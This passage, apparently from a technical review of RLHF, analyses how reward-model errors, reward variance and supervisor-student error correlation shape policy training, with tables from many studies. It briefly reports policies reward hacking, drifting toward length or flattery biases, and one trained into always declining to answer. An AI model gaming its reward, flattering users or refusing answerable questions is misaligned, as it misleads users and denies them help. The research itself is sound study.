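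*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) disputes how much of this agreement is surprising. Otherwise independent models will fail together on hard questions, and neither study's baseline accounts for that. When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess correlation shrank and some turned slightly negative. But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own results, so a mistake they all make looks like a hard question. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation vanished, and it returned as they added models from other companies.

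The newest evidence suggests that the strongest models' errors really do overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The three models averaged 92 per cent accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models. Adjusting for difficulty left the average correlation between frontier models almost unchanged on that benchmark. However, the adjustment used the small models' results to measure difficulty, so it could miss whatever is hard only for frontier models.

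The errors of frontier and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. This matters for weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor is less capable than the student by design. Goel and colleagues measured the trend toward similar errors among models of similar ability, so those models may converge while a weak supervisor and a strong student continue to err differently. However, a panel whose members err differently can still be less accurate. Adding the five small models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the independent evidence, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier models alone.

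### From labels to rewards

The weak-to-strong results support one part of the corrective claim, that a supervisor's usefulness depends on the mistakes its student already makes. They don't test whether a supervisor with the opposite preference corrects a student's habit. A CAPA of zero means that two models make independent errors on questions with right answers, but both could still prefer padded or flattering prose.

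*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) has the nearest theoretical result. It proves, for a simplified model, that a student with no preference against a misleading feature can still handle that feature better than its supervisor does, and that the improvement grows as the student and supervisor become less similar.

Labels and rewards also act differently on a student. With enough training, a student that imitates labels approaches the supervisor's own rate of right answers, wherever it began. A policy trained on a reward combines its starting tendency with the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor gives the right answer with probability $q$, and its log-probability for each answer serves as the reward. The exact solution is then $\operatorname{logit} p^* = \operatorname{logit} p_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{logit} q$. For a student that starts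 at 70 per cent:

| Supervisor's rate of right answers | Imitating its labels | Reward, β = 1 | Reward, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% | 0.9% |

The student's own knowledge reduces the effect of the supervisor's mistakes at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.25$ the student ends up wrong far more reliably than the supervisor. The training objective gave Goel and colleagues' student models some protection by also rewarding confidence in their existing answers.

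A student trained on labels also sees a fixed set of questions and answers, in which scattered mistakes can average out. A policy keeps generating new answers, so under stronger optimization it can exploit reward errors that had no effect in a short run. These can include errors that would have averaged out in the student's training.

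## Reward models that cannot tell a policy's outputs apart

A reward model that makes different mistakes from the policy can still fail to improve it. Reward training makes an answer more likely when it scores above the policy's average, so training barely changes the policy if all the answers it is likely to write get nearly the same score. This can happen even when the reward model ranks those answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues proved that training with such a reward model is slow, and that the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly.

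### Reward variance and the time it takes to improve

The reward variance for a prompt measures how widely the scores spread over a policy's answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's mean score. The last expression is half the average squared gap between the scores of two of the policy's answers, a gap whose size ranking accuracy ignores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so comparing reward models requires a common scale.

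Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. The theorem is

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\Big)^{-1/3},$$

with the variance taken before training. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The bound holds for the ground truth reward as well as the proxy, however accurate the reward model is. It works in one direction only: low variance guarantees slow progress, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. It is also fairly mild, since a thousandfold drop in variance raises the guaranteed minimum time tenfold.

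The reason lies in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Each answer contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability and to the distance of its score from the mean. If the common answers all score close to the mean and the exceptions are very rare, the gradient is close to zero. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance of the scores. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so the later theorem also needed to show that the objective's higher derivatives shrink, which keeps the objective nearly flat around the starting policy.

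Reward training can stall even when poor sampling is not the cause. Razin, Zhou and colleagues built small classification tasks in which they could compute the gradient exactly. They first taught a network several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was one the network had not learned. Reward training made little progress on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the same labels succeeded quickly. They identify attempts to reverse a model's existing behaviour, which is the purpose of a complementary bias, as a common source of the problem.

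### How much a bias has to act on

If a reward model adds $b$ points for a trait that appears at rate $p$, and the rest of the score is unrelated to the trait, the bias adds $b^2p(1-p)$ to the variance. This is the same factor $p(1-p)$ as in the covariance theorem, so the amount nearly vanishes when the habit is almost universal. Suppose a one-point penalty is the only thing that separates a policy's answers:

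| Rate of the habit | Reward variance | Chance that eight samples all score the same | Time to bring the rate to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% | 6.5 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 92% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 99% | 1,013 |

The third column uses a formula from *Goldilocks RL* (2026) for the chance that all $G$ samples get the same score, $p^G+(1-p)^G$. A group with identical scores contributes nothing to the update. The last column is in arbitrary units and assumes exact gradient ascent on a single log-odds value with no KL penalty, so the log-odds change at a rate of $|b|\,p(1-p)$.

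The exact solution of KL-regularized training shifts all three policies by the same amount in log-odds, but it doesn't show how long that takes. The differential equation used earlier for a constant bias also omits the slowdown, because it describes natural policy gradient. Razin and colleagues consider this method impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row per parameter.

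Training can also create a habit that it then can't undo. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to solve mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for retreating to a safe square and 0 for failing. Under both RLOO and GRPO, the network was retreating every time within a few gradient steps. Reaching the goal would still have earned more, but the network no longer did so, and it had no higher reward to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for other outcomes. They also found that a language model trained on maths problems with RLOO could end up always declining to answer.

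A nearly universal habit does not by itself make the total reward variance low. A policy that flatters the user in 99 per cent of its answers may still vary a lot in accuracy and length. Training would then proceed at a normal speed but mostly change accuracy and length. How much flattery changes depends on its covariance with the score.

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this covariance by retraining copies of a reward model to give more or fewer points for headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training any policy on these copies, they predicted that each feature would change in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured within prompts on the policy's own answers. For a constant bonus $b$ on a yes/no trait that appears with probability $p$, that covariance is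 $b\,p(1-p)$.

After 200 steps, the forecasts got the direction right for all 20 changes on which the six starting policies agreed, and they explained 82 per cent of the standardized change. A forecast that measured each bias by deleting the feature and rescoring the answer explained only 50 per cent, mainly because it missed effects on length. Two of the eight edited reward models made answers grow uncontrollably long, and the analysis excluded them under a rule set in advance. The experiment is strong evidence for the covariance rule, but it varied the policy's habits very little because the six starting policies came from the same training recipe with different random seeds.

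### Why different policies need different reward models

To prove that the best reward model depends on the policy, Razin and colleagues consider a prompt with two excellent answers, A and B. One reward model scores A at 1 and every other answer at −1, and a second does the same for B. Some policies produce A with at least a fixed probability but almost never produce B, while others do the reverse. All of them start with the same average ground truth reward.

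If a policy gives A 20 per cent of the time and B once in a million answers, its reward variance is 0.64 under the reward model that favours A and 0.000004 under the one that favours B. With the first reward model, the time needed to reach a given improvement stays below a fixed limit if the KL coefficient is small enough. With the second, the minimum time grows without limit as B becomes rarer, increasing tenfold when B becomes a hundred times rarer. The results are reversed for a policy that gives B 20 per cent of the time and A once in a million answers.

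The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for each answer, so the policy can't learn about B from similar answers, as a neural network might. The theorem is about how fast the policy learns, not about harm, since both reward models favour an excellent answer. It even counts against the simplest version of the corrective claim, because the policy learns faster from the reward model that favours an answer the policy already gives fairly often.

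Another theorem in the same paper shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve it, because the model's scores all lie in a narrow band. A reward model that misranks nearly every pair can improve the policy much faster if it scores one good answer far above the rest. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

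### A perfect ranking that trained a policy badly

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia-2.8B after supervised fine-tuning, using ArmoRM as a stand-in for the ground truth. Five of the reward models were those mentioned earlier, trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and UltraFeedback answers. The preferences for that training came from ArmoRM. They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserved the ranking of answers to each prompt.

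| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers rescaled each reward model so that its scores had a total variance of one across all prompts and answers. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63 per cent of the variation was between answers to the same prompt, the only part that can guide training. For ArmoRM, about three quarters of the variation was between prompts.

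The policy was trained with RLOO for six epochs, or three passes over the prompts. Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, using one of the trained reward models worked better than using ArmoRM directly.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in ground truth reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the ground truth gain, at −0.28 on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with the ground truth gain, at 0.94.

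Those correlations come from six reward models, one of them designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers always rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects there. Three variations of the experiment with Pythia-1B gave a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 between variance and ground truth gain, although variance still predicted the proxy gain fairly well.

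Shrinking the reward model's scores also weakened the training target. Dividing scores by a thousand has much the same effect on the exact solution as multiplying $\beta$ by a thousand, which would raise it from 0.05 to around 50 on half the prompts. On those prompts, the policy would have stayed close to its starting point however long it trained. The experiment shows that a perfect ranking isn't enough, but part of the loss came from the weaker target rather than from slow progress towards it.

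Still, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of ground truth reward with less divergence from the starting policy. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own answers trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Training the reward model on comparisons between the policy's own answers probably helped because it made the reward model distinguish between answers the policy was likely to write.

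### Four reward models and six policies

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Some policies were base models that the researchers had fine-tuned, and others were Meta's own instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the gain in ground truth reward after one pass over the prompts, averaged over three runs, with each reward model's score on the original RewardBench in brackets:

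| Policy | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
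| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The gains are comparable only within a row, because the researchers rescaled the rewards separately for each policy.

Each of the three smallest policies had a different best reward model, though the top two for Pythia-1B are too close to rank. The clearest reversal is that RM-Tulu did better than GRM-Llama by 0.042 for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B but worse by 0.027 for the instruction-tuned version. A shared model family doesn't explain the reversal, since both policies are Llama models of the same size.

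The reversal did not appear in the larger policies, where GRM-Llama came first every time. In a repeat of the 1B experiments with GRPO, RM-Tulu also lost its lead on the fine-tuned Llama, and the four reward models were within 0.016 of one another. The best reward model can therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the policy.

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and its score also rose the most for each. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, its score rose by 0.898, compared with 0.487 for GRM-Gemma, but the ground truth gains were almost equal. RM-Gemma-2B was never the best by ground truth and came last for four policies. It ranked 64 to 68 per cent of the policies' answers correctly, compared with 70 to 76 per cent for the other reward models. Anything that spreads the scores apart raises the variance, so a strong bonus for length or flattery can raise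 it as easily as sound judgement of quality can.

The runs support the claim that a reward model's benefit depends on the policy, but every combination raised the ground truth reward, so no reward model helped one policy and harmed another. The researchers also did not remove individual biases to measure their contributions.

### Raising the variance

Multiplying the scores to spread them further apart also multiplies the noise in the gradient estimates. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, it did not change the overall pattern.

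GRPO automatically rescales each prompt's scores by dividing them by their standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for yes/no rewards, this gives extra weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to prompts whose rate $p$ is near 0 or 100 per cent. In the invented example of a one-point penalty, the division cuts the time needed from 108 to about 20 when the rate starts at 99 per cent, and from 6.5 to 3 when it starts at 80 per cent, so the more entrenched habit still takes longer. The extra weight disappears if other traits make the scores vary, because the standard deviation is then no longer small.

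Noise also limits this remedy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division makes gradient estimates noisier on prompts with low reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved quality and diversity when the reward came from a learned, Bradley-Terry style model.

In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead spread out the scores within each group of answers while preserving their order and mean. The top answers get the highest allowed score, the bottom ones get the lowest, and any others share a single value in between. The paper reports faster training than with ordinary GRPO. But the method keeps the reward model's ranking mistakes, and it can turn a small score gap in the wrong direction into a large one. Because it changes the gaps between scores,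 it also changes the policy that KL-regularized training would eventually reach.

Changing the policy before reward training may work better. On a question-answering dataset where many prompts had low reward variance, Razin, Zhou and colleagues tried higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus, and none beat the default settings. Adding a supervised phase before reward training raised the final average reward from 0.10 to 0.54. For some datasets, a supervised phase with only 1 per cent of the examples and 40 per cent of the usual steps reached 96 per cent of the reward achieved with the full phase. By the same logic, training on a few examples that lack a nearly universal habit could correct it more effectively than a larger penalty, because the policy would then produce some outputs without the habit, which the reward model could score higher.

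### What happens in longer runs

These results mostly concern the first few epochs. Razin and colleagues note that with enough training on a proxy, the ground truth reward levels off sooner than it would if the policy were trained on it directly, and may then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 on a separate gold-standard measure but had dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the untrained version of the judge scored 542 at that step, so which judge was better depended on when training stopped.

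Wang and colleagues found a similar limit to their forecasts. The covariance rule's ranking of their edited reward models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with how far the proxy reward pulled ahead of a gold-standard reward over the first 30 steps. By step 200, the ranking of the planted edits had reversed, though the ranking of real reward model upgrades held.

ArmoRM, the ground truth here, is itself a reward model, so if it shares a bias with the proxy, the policy's drift towards that bias counts as an improvement.

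## Reward errors that speed training up

A wrong score can sometimes train a policy faster than the right one. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that scoring a passable answer too low can bring the policy to the best answer much sooner, provided the policy already gives the passable answer often. The scoring error is a complementary bias that corrects the policy's habit of giving the passable answer.

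### Which answers gain probability

The model has one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. Each answer has its own adjustable logit $\theta(y)$, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Under policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO, RLOO and GRPO, the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. The bracket is the answer's advantage, so the push on an answer is its probability times its advantage. A common answer that scores slightly above average can therefore get a stronger push than a rare answer that scores far above it. The average never falls during this kind of training, so an answer that scores below it at the start never gets an upward push.

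Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the policy's answers score 0 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The best answer explains that air scatters blue light more than red. A passable one mentions scattering but doesn't explain the colour, and a bad one says that the sky reflects the sea. The effect of a scoring mistake depends on which answer it affects and how often the policy gives that answer:

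| Mistake | Effect on training | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The sea answer scores higher than the best one | The policy learns the sea answer | Harmful |
| The sea answer is common and scores 0.5 | The policy may stall on it before finding the best answer | Harmful |
| The sea answer scores −0.3 instead of −1 | It is still below average and gets no upward push | Benign |
| The policy almost never gives the sea answer, which scores 0.5 | The push is close to zero | Benign |
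| The passable answer is common and scores −1 | The policy moves away from it, towards the best answer | Beneficial |

### Stuck on a passable answer

In their main simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a true reward of 1, a passable answer 0.8 and three bad answers −1. The push on each answer at the start of training follows from the formula:

| Answer | Starting probability | Push with true scores | Push if the passable answer scores −1 |
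|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Passable | 50% | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With true scores, the passable answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's, so the best answer's probability falls even though its logit rises. In the simulation, the policy trained with true scores put most of its probability on the passable answer and stagnated, while the policy trained with the mistaken score moved directly to the best answer.

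Solving the equations for this starting point shows that, with the mistaken score, the best answer reaches 90 per cent after about 15 units of time. With true scores, it first drops to about one answer in 5,000 and takes roughly 35,000 units to reach 90 per cent.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why the trap is so strong. As long as the policy gives some bad answers, they pull its average score below 0.8, so the passable answer keeps a positive advantage. That answer is also very likely, so the update pushes it up at nearly full strength. By their formula, once the policy nearly always gives the passable answer, the best answer gains on it only if it is at least 4.5 times as likely as the bad answers combined.

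Low reward variance at the start can't explain the delay, because the true scores begin with a variance of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the mistaken scores. The variance under the true scores collapses later, when the policy settles on the passable answer.

Changing the algorithm can also get training out of the trap, without any error in the reward. Mei and Osband change the update so that rare answers with below-average scores have little effect, which removes most of the support for the passable answer. They prove that this works when every answer has its own logit, but give a counterexample where prompts share parameters. An entropy bonus also helps, though it changes the policy that training converges to.

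### How much the theorem guarantees

Let $p$ be the best answer's starting probability. Shang and colleagues prove that reaching a nearly maximal true reward takes

$$t_{\text{true}} \ge C_1\, p^{-14/13} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{\text{mistaken}} \le C_2\, p^{-1},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend mainly on the rewards and on how close to the maximum the policy must get. Making the best answer ten times rarer multiplies the minimum time with true scores by about 12, and the maximum time with the mistaken score by 10. The difference between the two times therefore grows without limit as the best answer gets rarer.

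However, the ratio between the bounds grows very slowly, increasing less than threefold when the best answer becomes a million times rarer. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target within 0.1 of the maximum, the bounds guarantee an advantage only when $p$ is below about $10^{-78}$, because their constants are so loose. For these rewards, the theorem also requires $p$ to be below about one in a million and the bad answers to make up 4 to 8 per cent of the total. The simulation shows a huge advantage without meeting these conditions, so the effect probably extends well beyond the cases the proof covers.

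The theorem covers only the time to a nearly perfect result, and training on the true scores can work better in a short run. If the best answer starts with a probability of one in a million, training with the mistaken score needs nearly 400,000 units of time to make it common. Until then the policy mostly gives passable and bad answers, while a policy trained on the true scores would soon earn about 0.8. If the best answer starts with zero probability, the mistaken score gives −1 to every answer the policy can produce, so the policy learns nothing.

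Without a KL penalty, both runs in the example eventually reach the best answer, so the mistake saves time but doesn't improve the final policy. With a penalty, the mistake could save time and also improve the final policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution gives the best answer 42 per cent of the time with the true scores and practically always with the mistaken score.

The assumption of separate logits matters more. In a neural network, making one answer likelier also changes the probability of others. Shang and colleagues model this by giving each answer a list of features $\phi(y)$. The push on the best answer $y_\star$ then includes a term from the passable answer $y_{\text{med}}$:

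$$\pi(y_{\text{med}})\,\big[r(y_{\text{med}}) - \bar r\,\big]\,\langle \phi(y_\star), \phi(y_{\text{med}})\rangle.$$

If the inner product is negative, pushing the policy towards the passable answer lowers the best answer's logit. Training on true scores then stalls for even longer, and from some starting points the policy never reaches the best answer. If the two answers are similar, the inner product is positive and learning the passable answer helps the policy learn the best one. Marking down a very similar answer can then stop the policy from ever strongly favouring the best one, so the error that was beneficial becomes harmful. A proof with one wrong line probably has a lot in common with the correct proof, so penalising it severely could be counterproductive.

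### Four policies and thirteen reward models

Shang and colleagues used this theory to design a better test of reward models. Their harm-aware accuracy works like ordinary ranking accuracy, but it doesn't count a misranking as an error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average reward for that prompt, because such an answer shouldn't gain probability. For example, suppose the policy's average is 0 and a reward model gives the better answer −0.5 and the worse one −0.2. Only ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. If the policy's average were −0.4, both measures would count it.

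The researchers trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO and a KL coefficient of 0.01. ArmoRM again served as a proxy for the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground truth reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Both measures were considerably worse predictors when computed on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

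The published scores also show what would happen if a developer simply picked the top reward model on each measure:

| Policy | Largest gain from any reward model | Gain with highest ordinary accuracy | Gain with highest harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.374 | 0.278 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.457 | 0.376 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
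| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.257 | 2.187 | 2.187 |

Selecting by harm-aware accuracy identifies the best reward model for both Llama policies, makes no difference for Qwen and does slightly worse for OLMo. These choices depend on small margins, and for OLMo the top two reward models differed by the equivalent of one prompt in 500.

In the same runs, unlike in Razin and colleagues' experiments, one reward model improved some policies and made others much worse. Of the 13 reward models, the small InternLM2-1.8B produced the largest gain for OLMo, but it lowered the ground truth reward by 1.945 for Llama-3.2-1B and by 0.969 for Qwen. A GPT model compared answers from before and after training, and it picked the trained policy's answer 63 per cent of the time for OLMo but only 1 per cent of the time for Llama-3.2-1B.

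Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict the failure, since InternLM2 scored almost the same for the Llama policy it ruined (0.850) as for OLMo (0.854). The researchers didn't investigate the cause. Model family alone doesn't explain it, because the larger Llama policy improved by 0.220. The policies' different starting habits might explain it, but nobody has tested that by removing individual biases from the reward model.

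Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, using language models to grade answers against a list of criteria. They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical questions. With a weak grader, LFM2 24B, the 8-billion-parameter policy still finished above its starting level on hard questions, but the 1.7-billion-parameter policy finished well below where it started.

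Plesner and colleagues also measured how closely each grader agreed with frontier models. Agreement helped identify very poor graders but not the best one. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with the frontier models more than Grok 4.20 did, yet the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 after training with GPT-OSS and 0.46 with Grok. They did not determine which grading errors caused the differences, so their results don't show that any errors helped.

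### Credit for partly correct answers

If only a fully correct answer has any value, giving half a point for a half-correct one is a reward error. The theory predicts that a policy may then stall at half-correct answers if it gives them much more often than fully correct ones.

Shang and colleagues tested this by adding two formatting instructions to each prompt and training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. In one pair, the answer had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The policy initially followed one of these instructions much more often than the other, and with partial credit it learned only the easier one.

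The all-or-nothing reward taught both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether the policy produced enough fully correct answers by chance. Another pair of instructions required exactly 13 numbers and every word on a new line. The policy initially followed these two instructions at similar rates, and both rewards worked well. Llama and OLMo policies showed the same pattern with other pairs.

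For some pairs, however, the policy learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, even though it initially followed one far more often than the other. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed on such pairs, often because the policy almost never followed both instructions at first. The starting rates are therefore a useful warning, but they aren't enough to predict which reward will work.

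Partial credit can be essential when a model almost never produces a fully correct answer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs for a family of puzzles that it couldn't solve in 128 attempts. The model learned nothing when only programs that passed every test were rewarded. Credit for each test passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs fully correct.

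Sun and colleagues succeeded by using the two rewards in sequence, warming up with partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. The partial credit had made complete solutions just likely enough for the stricter reward to reinforce them. This reward error therefore helped early in training but became an obstacle later.

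### Marking down likely proofs

These language-model experiments test what happens when a reward overrates incomplete answers. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tested something closer to the beneficial error by deliberately underrating answers that the policy already gave often. The policy was trained to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It made 32 attempts at each problem. A correct proof lost up to 25 per cent of its reward, with the largest deduction for the proof the policy was most likely to write. Incorrect proofs still scored zero.

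Over one pass through 9,600 problems, the untrained model solved 7,707, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the deduction solved 8,065. But that version also used a stronger KL penalty and two rounds of updates per batch. With those changes and no deduction, the policy solved 8,008, so the deduction accounts for only 57 more. The deduction also slightly lowered the chance of success when the policy had only one or two attempts.

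The deduction helped the policy keep rarer kinds of proof that solved other problems. It wasn't moving the policy away from mediocre answers, because the likely proofs here were fully correct. The deduction also changes during training, because He and colleagues rank the proofs by the current policy's probabilities. As a rare proof becomes common, its deduction grows, whereas a fixed bias in a reward model would keep favouring it.
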